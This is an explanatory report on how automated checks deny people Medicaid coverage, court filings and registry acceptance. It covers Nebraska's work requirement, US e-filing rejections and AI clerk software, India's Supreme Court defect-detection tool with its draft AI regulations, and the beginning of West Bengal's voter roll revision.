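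Overall, 7% of members lost their insurance, but among those the software could not match, the share was roughly a fifth to a quarter. Matched members ran almost no risk. If 74% of the 7,600 members passed automatically, about 2,000 had to act, and the 533 who lost coverage were 27% of them. If 40% had to act, as in the earlier estimate, the share was about 18%.

Besides the 557 denials, the state did not enroll 4,434 applicants for "any other reason". Many of them may have earned too much or belonged in another program, and others may have been unable to complete the paperwork. The small number of denials suggests that the 86% figure leaves this group out. If so, including the whole group would mean that only about four in ten applicants got through. That estimate is surely too low, but nobody outside the agency can say by how much unless the state breaks down the category.

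Early losses among members are smaller than many forecasts. If 7% of all 70,000 members lost coverage in the first round of renewals, that would be about 4,900 people. Policy groups had predicted that between 15,000 and 25,000 Nebraskans could lose coverage. But the 4,900 figure does not include rejected applicants or people who never applied. From 2027, members will also have to renew every six months instead of yearly. In Indiana, the program with six-month renewals lost the largest share of its recipients.

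### Who did not get through

Eli McCreary of Omaha, who has diabetes and a chronic lung disease, left a drug treatment program in March 2026 and was diagnosed with kidney cancer in June. According to NPR, a hospital then called to say that he no longer had Medicaid and that it would cancel his appointments unless he paid. A call center worker told him that he hadn't fulfilled his work requirement. "I can't walk. I can hardly breathe," McCreary said. Serious illness and substance use disorder are both grounds for exemption, so this was very likely a false rejection. His insurer eventually agreed to fix the problem because he had turned 65, which put him outside the rule's age range. By then he had lost more than two months of treatment time, according to Nebraska Appleseed.

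Some Medicaid recipients had trouble finding out whether the work requirement applied to them. A state employee told a legally blind mother in Lincoln, whom Nebraska Appleseed calls Jane Doe, that she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14. She considered using her remaining coverage to have doctors remove a port that she needed for daily infusions. The requirement did not apply to her because she was not in the Medicaid expansion group. Neither the state's website nor any notice showed her category, and she learned it only from the third employee she spoke to, after more than an hour on the phone.

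Nebraska tried to reach people with more than 75,000 letters, 38,000 text messages and 10,000 emails, as well as television and radio advertisements. But a Tradeoffs producer who tested the help line had to call several times and wait about 30 minutes to reach a person, and one call dropped. The state had decided not to add staff for the new work, although it budgeted $8.2 million over two years for contractors to make this and other Medicaid changes.

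Gonshorowski chose the number of appeals as his measure of wrongful losses, calling it "the ultimate bellwether". It is a poor measure of this mistake because a person who did not understand the first letter is unlikely to manage an appeal. Sheila Perdue in Indiana never filed one. When the podcast's host, Dan Gorenstein, raised this problem, Gonshorowski answered that the state hoped to reach such people earlier, through outreach and calls from staff.

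### The case for the requirement

Supporters say work requirements move people into jobs and reserve public money for those who need it. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, called the policy "a hand up, not a handout", according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*. Gonshorowski wants to use the new data to refer people to job programs, and the agency has been working with the state's labor department on this. The referrals may help some people, though Arkansas's experience gives little reason to expect a large effect on employment.

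Most of Nebraska's recorded Medicaid coverage losses came from the burden of proving work. Diana and Mudumala report that about 65% of the adults without dependent children who could be subject to the rule in Nebraska already worked 80 hours a month or attended school. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the US House of Representatives, has argued that 20 hours a week of work or volunteering is not too much to ask of able-bodied young men, Good Morning America reported, but his argument does not address the burden of proving those hours.

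Supporters also expect the federal government to save $325 billion over ten years. Medicaid costs less when it covers fewer people, whether they have left for a job with insurance, declined to work or failed to return a form. The total is therefore a poor measure of how well the policy separates these groups.

### The option to delay

On November 13, 2026, CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless period" until June 30, 2027. The work requirement still begins on January 1. States that take the option must check whether people comply, but can suspend denials and removals of otherwise eligible people who don't show that they comply, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). Dan Brillman, a federal official, said that if data show someone is working, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it", as quoted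 in Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026).

States have until December 11 to decide whether to delay enforcing Medicaid work rules (Galewitz, 2026, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). By November 20, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to delay (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). The full list of states planning to delay was not yet known in early December.

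More time will help states connect more databases, but other changes may reduce the number of cases the software can settle. In June 2026 the Trump administration put forward a stricter standard for medical exemptions. During 2027 people can just tell the state that they are too sick to work. From 2028 they would have to prove that their condition prevents them from working, probably with a doctor's note, and a diagnosis code might no longer be enough. More than two dozen states have sued to block the rule. If it stands, some people Nebraska now exempts automatically could start getting letters.

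The delay also lets states measure false rejections, which agencies can rarely do. For six months, a participating state's software will identify people who would otherwise have lost coverage, and those people will still be enrolled and in contact with their doctors and insurers. The state could phone a random sample of them and ask whether they had been working, studying or ill.

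## Electronic court filing in the United States

A person who loses Medicaid over a missing form can usually apply again, but someone whose lawsuit a court clerk rejects may be unable to refile because the deadline for suing has passed. In California, for example, the deadline for a personal injury suit is two years. Self-represented litigants must pass the same screening as law firms. At least one party has no lawyer in three-quarters of civil cases in state courts, according to the Filing Fairness Project (2023), a program at Stanford Law School.

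### From upload to file stamp

Illinois has required people to file nearly all civil cases electronically since 2018. *Improving the E-Filing Experience for Self-Represented Litigants in Illinois* (Chavan, 2022), a study for the state's court administration, describes the process. The filer registers with one of 13 approved companies, known as electronic filing service providers, and uses its website to enter details of the case, upload the documents and pay. The provider sends everything to the electronic filing manager, a statewide system operated by the software company Tyler Technologies. A county court clerk then reviews the submission and accepts or rejects it. Accepted documents get an official stamp and go into the court's records, while rejected ones go back to the filer with instructions.

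The filer also has to choose a filing code from a menu to identify the type of document. In Orange County, California, software sorts documents into staff queues by the type the filer chose and calculates the fee from the filer's information.

Orange County Superior Court's *Preliminary Evaluation of the E-Filing Pilot Project* (2014) compares electronic filing with paper filing. At the counter, staff checked a document while the filer waited and handed it back if something was wrong. Online, a clerk may not open a document until long after the filer sends it, but the filer gets the reason for a rejection as soon as the clerk enters it. Paper filings sent by mail were also returned by mail, so electronic filing isn't always slower. The court found that staff reviewed a larger share of documents sooner than before.

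File & ServeXpress, a company that sells e-filing services, found that courts reject an average of 3.7% of electronic filings. It also sorted 2022 rejections by reason. The table lists the most common formal defects, with examples from the company and from Illinois.

| Defect | Example | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filing code | A person who missed a court date does not know to choose "Motion to Vacate" | Not counted separately |
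| Wrong file type, combined PDFs, bad scans and similar faults | The filer uploads a photo, or puts several forms in one PDF when the court wants them apart | 11% |
| Wrong case number or misspelled name | The number on the document differs from the one in the system | 11% |
| Incomplete document | The filer leaves a box unchecked | 9% |
| Signature | The signature is missing, undated or illegible | 6% |
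| Fee | The filer selects the wrong fee type | 3% |

Most other rejections involved problems such as duplicate filings, scheduling and missing proof that the other side had received the papers. Fewer than 1% were for lateness.

File & ServeXpress does not give separate rejection rates for lawyers and self-represented litigants, and a published comparison is hard to find. The rate for self-represented litigants is probably well above 3.7%, because the company mostly addresses its advice to law firms, whose staff file often and learn each court's requirements.

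### A complaint rejected after the time limit

In *Death by rejection*, Hong (2026), a California trial lawyer and former court clerk, illustrates what a late rejection can do. In this hypothetical case, with dates added here, the time limit for a personal injury claim ends on March 13. The plaintiff's lawyer files the complaint on March 10 and gets confirmation that it arrived. On March 31, the clerk rejects it because the lawyer picked the wrong fee category.

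The lawyer can correct the category in a minute, but the new filing is dated March 31, so the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss it as too late. The plaintiff may lose the whole claim without anyone considering who caused the injury. If the lawyer had filed the complaint in person on March 10, the clerk would probably have pointed out the mistake and accepted the corrected version the same day.

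A judge can restore the original filing date of March 10 with a *nunc pro tunc* ("now for then") order. The order rests on the principle that a person has filed a paper once they deposit it with the clerk and ask the clerk to file it, which a California appeals court applied in *Rojas v. Cutsforth* (1998). The plaintiff has to make a separate request to the judge and show that the clerk was wrong to reject the complaint. Hong objects that this makes people work to recover a right they should never have lost. A self-represented litigant is also unlikely to know that such an order exists.

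California's e-filing statute gives filers some further protection, which Hong's column doesn't mention. The statute pauses the time limit from the day the court receives a complaint until the rejection notice goes out, plus one day, as long as the filer changes only what was wrong. In the example, the plaintiff would have about four days after March 31 to file again. That is enough for a lawyer who reads the notice at once, but could easily be too short for someone who first has to learn what a fee category is.

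The pause covers only complaints and cross-complaints (claims by a defendant), but other papers also have deadlines. Hong warns that if a clerk rejects a defendant's answer on a Friday afternoon, the defendant may be in default by Monday morning and can lose without a trial. Rejecting a request for an emergency hearing in effect cancels the hearing.

### What a clerk may refuse

The written rule in federal courts is the most lenient. Under Rule 5(d)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a clerk must not refuse to file a paper solely because its form breaks the federal rules or a local rule or practice. The committee that drafted this provision in 1991 reasoned that enforcing rules about form is a judge's job and that a clerk's refusal can make a person miss a deadline. The clerk can still tell the filer about the defect, and the judge can order a correction, but the paper keeps its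 original filing date.

In most federal trial courts, a lawyer's complaint enters the record as soon as the lawyer files it in CM/ECF, the federal e-filing system. People who represent themselves, known as pro se litigants, usually can't file this way. Reagan, Giffin and Germano (2022) found in *Federal Courts' Electronic Filing by Pro Se Litigants* that pro se litigants could seldom use the system to start a case, even in courts that let them use it later. These litigants submit the complaint on paper or, in some courts, by email or upload, and court staff check it before adding it to the record.

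The rules also vary by district. Of the 94 federal district courts, 29 generally prohibit electronic filing by self-represented litigants, 54 let them ask for permission, ten generally allow it and one generally requires it, according to *United States District Courts' Local Rules and Procedures on Electronic Filing* (Reagan, 2025). Some courts worry about mistakes and abusive filings. But courts that had let self-represented litigants file electronically told Reagan and colleagues that they had fewer problems than expected, and staff no longer had to scan those litigants' papers.

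California's courts have also limited what clerks may refuse. In *Rojas*, the appeals court called a clerk's functions "purely ministerial", meaning that the clerk applies the rules without exercising judgment. A clerk therefore has no discretion to reject a complaint that substantially conforms to the local rules. In 2010, *Mito v. Temple Recycling Center* went further and held that a clerk must file any complaint that meets the state's requirements, even if it does not meet additional local requirements.

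According to Hong's column, clerks nonetheless reject documents over a missing electronic bookmark or a typo in a lawyer's address. Hong gives no figures on how often this happens. Hong sympathizes with clerks, who have large backlogs and too few staff, and accepts that they must refuse some filings. Hong proposes that clerks file any document that has the essential elements and then notify the party of the defect. The other side could object if the defect matters.

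The Arkansas Administrative Office of the Courts' *Electronic Filing Rejection Policy* (2025) gives staff a short list of reasons to reject a document. They must reject it if it is illegible, if it has the wrong case number, if the filer sent it to the wrong case or court, or if the filer has not paid a required fee. A new case also needs the right cover form. The front page must have a blank space for the court's stamp, which seems out of date for an electronic system. Filers are supposed to remove links to outside websites, but staff may not reject a document for including one.

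More importantly, the policy requires staff to contact the filer before rejecting anything, explain the defect and give the filer a chance to correct it. This restores some of the help people used to get at the counter, and it is much more than Indiana's welfare clients got from a letter about "failure to cooperate". However, the policy does not set a deadline for corrections or specify which filing date a corrected document carries. If a time limit runs out while the clerk and the filer exchange messages, the filing could still be treated as late.

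### Filing without a lawyer in Illinois

Chavan interviewed five legal navigators, who help people without lawyers use the courts. Three came from a volunteer program that employs recent graduates, and two were courthouse staff. Another 24 clerks and court staff took part in four focus groups. Chavan also analyzed a survey that the court administration had been emailing to self-represented litigants since spring 2021, but did not interview any of them. Of the survey's respondents, 57% said that filing was difficult or very difficult, and 37% said it took them more than an hour. Two navigators thought it should take 15 to 20 minutes.

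The system sent the survey only to people who had submitted a filing. Anyone who gave up is missing from the results, so the true share who had difficulty may well be higher. But people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The court could also still reject a document after it was submitted. One respondent, a former IT manager and programmer, had spent all day working out what to do, "and now they reject what I sent".

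Several navigators named the filing code as a major problem. One said that "about 70 to 80 percent have the wrong filing code". One person's estimate should not be read as a rejection rate, especially since navigators mostly see people who need help, and some see them only after a rejection. Still, many people are likely to choose the wrong code from a menu that requires them to know terms such as "Motion to Vacate".

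Rejections can also be expensive. One navigator said that filing cost $334 and that refunds took two weeks after a rejection, so anyone who refiled sooner had to pay again. One woman had paid nearly $1,000 after several attempts. After the court rejected her filing three times, a judge referred her to a navigator, who helped her over Zoom. The court rejected it a fourth time, and the navigator then filed it for her.

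Rejection rates do not include people who never managed to file. One courthouse banned cell phones, but the filing system required users to verify an email address, which they could not do on the court's computers. The navigator there had to send people back to the parking lot to click the verification link. Some returned the following week, and others never came back.

Orange County Superior Court's own survey had more favorable results, with self-represented litigants as satisfied with e-filing as lawyers were. Only 14% of each group replied, including 303 people without lawyers, and all were supposed to have filed electronically already. The findings from the two states are still compatible, because Orange County asked people to compare e-filing with paper, and a person can find a website difficult and still prefer it to a trip to the courthouse.

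### Software that accepts and rejects

Texas court clerks spend an average of 2.15 minutes reviewing each "envelope", a set of documents filed together, according to Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a presentation to the state's Judicial Council. Texas courts receive more than 9.4 million envelopes a year, so reviewing them takes the equivalent of about 161 full-time employees. Vendors now offer to do part of this work with AI.

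File & ServeXpress' product page *AI Clerk Review* describes a tool that checks filings for signatures, proof of service (delivery to the other side) and other court requirements. In the first phase, "Guided Review", the software flags possible defects and directs staff to them. In the second, "Automated Thresholds", it "accepts or rejects filings based on court-defined criteria and rules". The company does not define these thresholds. In similar software, a threshold is often a level of confidence, so a court might let the program act alone when its confidence that a signature is missing is at least 98%.

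The company also states that "court staff maintain control over every filing decision", which is hard to reconcile with the second phase. If the software rejects a complaint before anyone looks at it, staff have chosen the criteria and can inspect the record afterwards, but they have not made that decision. The process diagram ends with a step headed "Court Staff Review & Final Decision", under which the company promises only that "the court retains oversight". If a clerk does confirm each rejection, the claim is accurate, but then the second phase saves little work on rejections compared with the first. The company also advertises "cutting down what reaches staff", which suggests that staff do not see every filing.

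Automatic rejection would also fit poorly with California law. "Substantially conforms" is a flexible standard for complaints, and a threshold would turn it into a fixed rule. Clerks have no discretion to refuse a complaint that substantially conforms to the rules, so they can hardly delegate that discretion to a program. File & ServeXpress names no court that uses AI Clerk Review. San Francisco Superior Court chose the company to manage its e-filing in 2024, according to the court's *The Court Partners with File & ServeXpress for New eFiling Manager System* (2024), but whether the court uses this tool is not established.

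Courts in Texas and Florida use AI to review filings. In Tarrant County, Texas, Tyler Technologies divides the work among five programs that it calls robots. The first takes new filings from the queue. The second downloads the PDF and classifies the document, and the third compares what the filer typed with what the document contains. The fourth accepts, returns or rejects the filing, and the fifth updates the court's records. The process combines AI that reads documents with data matching and fixed rules.

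The same software can also correct some defects. It translates statewide filing codes into local ones, updates the description of a filing and moves the court's stamp to a blank part of the page. If a program can identify a document as a motion to vacate, it can often fix the code too, and the court has little reason to send the document back. Clerks in the Illinois focus groups similarly asked for the system to do in the background whatever it could determine automatically.

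Dallas County has gone further. Tyler Technologies' *Dallas County Proves AI Can Work Responsibly at Scale* reports that AI "fully" processes 90% of the county's district family and civil filings and 70% of its county probate and civil filings. The county aims for a fully automated, "lights out" system, although the company also stresses human oversight. The 90% probably covers only the document types automated so far, because the county expects to double the volume by adding the rest.

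Palm Beach County, Florida, automates the processing of more than 50,000 documents a month, and people review about half of them, according to Tyler Technologies' *On the Docket*. The county also uses AI to review applications from people who say they cannot afford court costs, according to the Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025), which does not say who makes the decision. In Charlotte County, Florida, a program called Intellidact AI checks filings for errors and extracts data from those that have none. It sends doubtful filings to staff, who decide what to do, Smart Cities Connect reported.

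Charlotte County's approach is the safest for filers, because wrongly accepting a complaint does much less harm than wrongly rejecting one. A court could therefore let software accept filings by itself and require a clerk to review every proposed rejection. With a rejection rate around 4%, the court would keep most of the time savings.

### How often the software is wrong

The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* gives one of the few published accuracy figures. It describes a Texas court that uses Tyler's software to check whether filings meet the minimum standards. The software's accuracy rose from about 60% to almost 95% after staff reviewed its decisions and gave feedback. The center calls this better than human performance but does not give the clerks' own accuracy or explain how it was measured. The software's mistakes could range from a wrong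 label, which a clerk can fix later, to the rejection of a valid complaint.

Tarrant County's figures provide a little evidence. The table combines its county courts at law and probate courts. The periods overlap, and the figures for the first period come from an earlier presentation, Tyler Technologies' *Tyler's CSI Solution Demo* (2023).

| | January to early November 2023 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
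|---|---|---|
| Filings the robots handled | 20,903 | 31,113 |
| Filings they returned | 10 | 448 |
| Share returned | 0.05% | 1.4% |

The court with 95% accuracy is probably in Tarrant County, since in both accounts the software stopped running on weekends because staff could not keep up with it. If so, most of the software's errors were filings it wrongly accepted or mislabeled, because even if all 448 returns were wrong, they would account for less than a third of a 5% error rate.

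But returns rose quickly, with nearly all of the 448 coming after early November 2023. If the robots had worked at a steady pace until then, they were returning roughly 2.5% of filings by the following winter and spring. Tyler does not explain the increase. The county may have let the robots deal with defects that staff had previously handled, and only the later presentation lists "reject" among the robots' possible actions.

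A return rate cannot show how many returns were mistaken. It is also not directly comparable with the 3.7% average at File & ServeXpress, because the robots handled only about 18% of the filings in these courts, probably the simpler ones. A court could measure false rejections fairly cheaply by having experienced clerks review a random sample of returned filings without telling them what the software decided. It should report results separately for people without lawyers, whose handwritten forms and phone photos are probably harder for a model to read.

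### More lawsuits, many of them drafted with AI

Courts wanted this software before chatbots became popular. Tarrant County began discussing it in 2018, and Dallas County had a surge of filings and fewer staff after Texas made e-filing mandatory in 2014. Self-represented litigants have since added to the workload. *Pro Se Automation* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that their share of non-prisoner federal civil cases rose from a long-term level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

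The evidence that AI caused this rise is inconclusive, although many people believe it did. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that this study and most similar ones do not rule out that people would have sued without AI. Tashea pointed to rising consumer debt as another possible cause. Self-represented filings in federal courts also rose nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession.

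There is clearer evidence that litigants are using AI to write. In November 2026, Stanford researchers published an analysis of complaints in four state courts. Ordinary AI detectors work badly on legal writing, which is full of stock phrases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore collected filings in which judges had found invented citations, a strong sign that someone had used AI. They then estimated what share of complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled ones from before ChatGPT.

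By this measure, AI-assisted drafting in Santa Clara County, California, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. The share was also over a third in San Francisco, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Both figures exclude debt collection cases. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reported that the share among self-represented litigants in Santa Clara County rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of complaints by lawyers also showed signs of AI. The researchers call their estimates conservative, and heavily edited chatbot drafts may well go undetected.

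AI may improve these complaints. Dan Ho, a law professor and co-author of the study, said that many people without lawyers use it in place of an internet search or a library visit. But it has not obviously helped them win. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a University of Miami law school study of federal cases, found that complaints with signs of AI cited more legal authorities, but judges were more likely to dismiss them, and at an earlier stage. These complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, who may have had weaker cases, so this finding does not show that AI hurt anyone's chances.

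Chatbots make formal defects a poorer guide to which lawsuits are worth a judge's time, because they can give a hopeless complaint the right headings and a full set of citations. People with good claims can still pick the wrong filing code or upload a photo instead of a PDF. As weak complaints become better formatted, a larger share of the people rejected over formal defects will have good claims. Courts facing more lawsuits may nonetheless be tempted to enforce the rules on form more strictly.

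## Software that finds defects in filings at India's Supreme Court

In the American courts described above, software mostly checks documents for the clerk. India's Supreme Court has also given some lawyers access to a program that finds formal defects, so the program could help filers avoid objections as well as helping staff raise them.

### How the registry checks a petition

Many cases reach the court as special leave petitions, which ask for permission to appeal against a lower court's decision. A petition usually needs a certified copy of that decision (one the lower court has confirmed as genuine), an affidavit and a *vakalatnama*, the signed form that authorizes a lawyer to act. Supporting documents, called annexures, must be legible and correctly labeled, and the pages must be numbered. Staff in the registry, the court's administrative office, check all this before the case goes to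 a judge. If they find defects, they notify the lawyer, who has to correct them.

In *When Filing Becomes a Battle*, Junaid (2026), an advocate at the court, accepts that these checks are necessary but complains that staff sometimes raise defects "in instalments". They may object first to the page numbers, then to the fee once the lawyer has fixed those, and then to the certified copy, even though all three defects were there from the start. Each round adds expense and delay, which matters most to someone facing arrest or the demolition of a home. Junaid gives no figures on how often this happens.

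The Supreme Court Rules of 2013 make repeated rounds of correction riskier. As Junaid describes them, the Registrar, a senior official, can allow a party at most 28 days in total to correct a filing. If the Registrar gives a lawyer ten days to renumber the pages and then ten more to pay the missing fee, only eight days remain to get the certified copy from another court.

Missing the limit does not automatically end the case. If a petition has a diary number and its defects remain 90 days after the registry reported them, the registry must put it before a judge, who decides what happens next. A party can also appeal the Registrar's order to a judge. Someone who underpays the fee by honest mistake keeps the original filing date after paying the rest, so a fee error is less dangerous than in Hong's California example.

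Junaid proposes that the registry send one complete list of defects and record why staff missed any that they raise later. This would prevent many of the extra rounds, but not all, because curing one defect can create another. For instance, if a lawyer adds a missing 12-page judgment, the page numbers and the index may both become wrong.

### What the IIT Madras tool does

In October 2023, the Supreme Court signed an agreement with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that covered several uses of AI, including automating court processes, according to the Supreme Court of India's *MOUs signed between Supreme Court and IIT Madras* (2023). By March 2025, the two had developed a tool that finds defects in filings and integrated it with the registry's e-filing software. The court had recently given 200 Advocates-on-Record, the lawyers qualified to file cases there, access to a prototype and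 asked for their feedback, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025).

The tool uses machine learning and optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text. According to *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government briefing by the Press Information Bureau, it examines petitions, annexures, formatting, compliance with the filing rules and metadata (details about the case), and flags possible defects. Neither the ministry nor the bureau explains how the tool tests for any particular defect. The table shows what a program would have to do to find some of the defects on Junaid's list, and how each check could produce a false alarm.

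| Defect | What the software would have to do | Possible cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong page numbers | Read the number on every page and check the order | The scanner cut off a corner |
| Missing annexure | Compare the index with the documents that follow | Someone wrote the label by hand |
| No certified copy | Find the lower court's stamp or seal | The seal is too faint in the scan |
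| Defective affidavit | Find the signature and the official's attestation | The signature overlaps a stamp |
| Summary doesn't match the orders requested | Compare the meaning of two passages | The lawyer described one request in two ways |

Once the software has read the numbers, it can apply a fixed rule for the first check, but the last requires it to understand legal language. The registry already requires typed copies of faint, handwritten or regional-language documents, so the software may not need to read some of the most difficult originals.

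Software could help reduce repeated objections by checking the whole petition at once and reporting every defect it finds. The court and IIT Madras have also been testing prototypes that cure defects and extract metadata. A program that corrects an index would save a lawyer more time than one that only reports the mistake.

The court plans to connect this software to its Integrated Case Management and Information System (ICMIS), which it uses to track cases. The connection could spare staff from typing in details already in the petition, but it could also copy mistakes, such as a misread name, into the official case record. The court could also program ICMIS to hold back a case until someone clears every flag, although the government has announced no such plan.

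### Warning the lawyer or helping the registry

It is unclear whether the tool warns lawyers before they submit a petition or checks it for the registry afterwards, and it may well do both. The Press Information Bureau writes that the flags let registry officials focus on "substantive checks", which suggests the tool is for staff. But lawyers have access to the prototype, and the bureau says its aim is "early detection and faster correction", which would also suit a warning before submission.

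If the program wrongly warns a lawyer before submission that an annexure is missing, the lawyer can check, find the annexure and go ahead, if the software allows it. If the registry sends the same mistake as an objection, the lawyer has to answer it while the case waits, possibly with the 28 days already running. Correct warnings are also more useful before submission.

However, an early warning would not bind the registry. A lawyer could fix every defect the software found and then receive different objections from staff, which would add a round of corrections instead of removing one. The court could reduce this risk by giving lawyers and staff the same automated check and having staff add anything it missed in a single list.

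The results for these 200 lawyers will also be a poor guide to how well the tool works for self-represented litigants. Advocates-on-Record know the court's requirements well and can recognize a false alarm, but someone filing without a lawyer may believe it and spend days looking for a document that is already in the petition.

### Still a prototype in 2026

The tool appears to have remained on trial in late 2026. In February the Press Information Bureau described it as a pilot with a limited group of lawyers. Tech Observer's *Supreme Court tests AI tools with IIT Madras under eCourts project* reports that a minister's later answer to parliament also listed it among prototypes under test. *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports the government's July 31 statement that two other AI tools, for legal research and dictation, were still in pilot testing,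 but does not mention the defect tool. Yogesh D.'s blog post of November 2, *Beyond Efficiency* (2026), says that registry officials still did the defect checks.

Some descriptions make the tool sound more established. The Ministry of Law and Justice called it "deployed" in 2025, but in the next sentence called it a prototype. The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, which represents the lawyers who file there, lists "AI-enabled e-filing systems" among the tools already in use, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the court could have added the software to its e-filing system while limiting who can use it.

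### Less friction, but no published error rates

Officials justify the tool by saying that checking filings takes a lot of staff time and that finding defects sooner reduces delay. The Press Information Bureau calls this "reducing procedural friction" and says the aim is not to automate the acceptance of filings. The argument is reasonable, and the registry's current system frustrates some lawyers. But the government has not published any results from the trial, such as whether lawyers who used the tool received fewer objections or had their cases registered sooner.

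*The silent gatekeeper*, an article by Daksh, an Indian research group that studies the courts, argues that the software could keep people from being heard. If it misreads the page numbers or reports a scanned annexure as missing, the court may register the case late. Lawyers and litigants don't know what it checks or what triggers a flag. The court has published no error rates by language or type of case, no count of false alarms, and no procedure for litigants to ask why the software flagged a filing. Daksh contrasts this with the Kerala High Court's policy for its lower courts, which requires records of AI use and human verification of the results.

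Daksh gives no example of the tool wrongly delaying a case, and the pilot may have done little harm so far because staff still check filings. The lack of information is still a problem. The court has been collecting feedback since 2025 and could at least publish how often lawyers disagreed with a flag. It also has little reason to keep the criteria secret. Publishing a fraud detector's rules might help people evade it, but a lawyer who knows about a page-number check can pass it by numbering the pages correctly, which is what the court wants.

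Yogesh D. adds that a model trained on old court data may reproduce past disparities. For example, if staff objected more often to filings in certain kinds of cases, a model could learn to do the same. Neither the ministry nor the bureau has described the data used to train the defect tool, so it is unclear whether this risk applies.

### The draft regulations of 2026

On June 3, 2026, the Supreme Court published draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, which would cover every court and tribunal in India. It later extended the deadline for comments from June 20 to July 15 (Supreme Court of India, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). There is no sign that the court has since changed or adopted the text, and a November 24 report on AI in Indian courts in Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, still described the rules as a draft. Even after adoption, the chief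 justice of each High Court would decide when the rules take effect in the courts under it.

Regulation 3 classes "defect scrutiny" as an administrative function, along with scheduling and calculating fees. Adjudicatory functions, by contrast, apply law to facts to determine someone's rights. European Union law similarly exempts some purely administrative court software from its stricter requirements. Checking for a missing page number is administrative, but Junaid's list of common objections also includes citing the wrong legal provision and missing the time limit. Identifying those defects can require legal judgment, and a late petition may fail altogether.

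Regulation 19 lets courts use AI to find defects, with prior written approval and under the "supervision and verification" of named officers. Regulation 8(3) weakens that oversight. Court staff must normally treat an AI tool's output as advice and take reasonable care to check it before using it. But if a tool does only administrative work and the court's AI Secretariat has certified its reliability, the draft treats its output as already verified. Staff could then send out the software's objections without checking them against the petition.

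The drafters were stricter about some other uses of AI. If courts used it to detect fraudulent documents, a person would have to review every result before anyone acted on it. For defects, the draft still gives the supervising officer full discretion to reject what the software reports, makes officers accountable for decisions they make with its help, and forbids AI to replace humans in decision-making. An officer would therefore remain responsible for an objection even if they had never looked at the page in question.

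The draft does not define how reliable a certified tool has to be, and a high score on individual checks can be misleading when each petition goes through many of them. If a program makes 30 checks on each petition, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a defect, about 26% of petitions without defects would receive at least one false objection. The Secretariat should therefore measure errors per petition as well as per check.

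Regulation 20(1)(e) provides some protection by banning any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" AI system from court processes that may materially affect a person's rights or liberty. Nobody may waive the ban. The draft's definition of a court process includes filing, so calling defect scrutiny administrative does not exempt it. A false objection that delays a petition against an arrest would probably affect the person's liberty. However, the software could meet this requirement fairly easily by naming the document it could not find and the page where that document should be, which is more than Indiana's welfare agency told its clients.

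An explainable tool can still be wrong, and the grievance procedure does not clearly cover its mistakes. Under Regulation 52, a party can apply to the court over harm from a use of AI that Regulation 20 prohibits. If a permitted tool misses an annexure, the party has no obvious claim under that provision, even when the output comes with a clear explanation. The draft leaves other legal remedies open, including the existing appeal against the Registrar's order. It also assigns general grievances about AI to a new national body and lets High Courts set up their own procedures. But it does not guarantee that a litigant with an urgent case can quickly get a person to check the page.

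The draft would answer part of Daksh's criticism. Courts would have to tell the parties when AI materially assists with a task that may affect their proceedings, assess a tool's risks before approving it, and audit it at least once a year. They would also publish annual summaries of the audits and of recorded incidents. But court institutions would do the auditing themselves, and the draft does not require them to publish their criteria for defects or their rate of false alarms. The incident summaries would also omit mistakes that nobody notices, and mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed once staff no longer have to check individual results.

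The draft regulations encourage courts to adopt AI, and one heading is "Innovation over Restraint". The Advocates-on-Record Association wants more caution and sent its comments to Justice P. S. Narasimha, who chairs the court's AI Committee, according to LiveLaw. It asked the court to audit its existing AI tools before the regulations take effect, and not to use AI in functions that directly affect litigants' rights until safeguards are in place, Bar and Bench reported. The draft would instead give courts a year after the regulations take effect to review tools already in use.

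The association also opposes a rule that would make lawyers and litigants attach a signed declaration whenever they use AI to prepare a document. The draft does not specify whether the registry could refuse a petition without one, but a missing declaration could easily become another formal defect. Filers would be responsible for false AI-generated material with or without the declaration. Attaching it would not show that a lawyer had checked the petition for invented cases, and a careful lawyer might forget to include it.

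## The revision of West Bengal's electoral roll, 2025 to 2026

By 2026, India's Election Commission had used matching software on the voters of entire states, while the Supreme Court was still testing its software for finding defects in filings. In West Bengal, which borders Bangladesh, the matching software flagged roughly 13 million of about 76 million registered voters. Judicial officers later removed 2.7 million people from the roll, and most of those who appealed are still waiting for a decision.

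The Commission announced the Special Intensive Revision (SIR) in June 2025. The revision began in the state of Bihar and required registered voters to return a new form. Officials started handing out forms in West Bengal and 11 other states and territories on November 4, 2025, according to Scroll.

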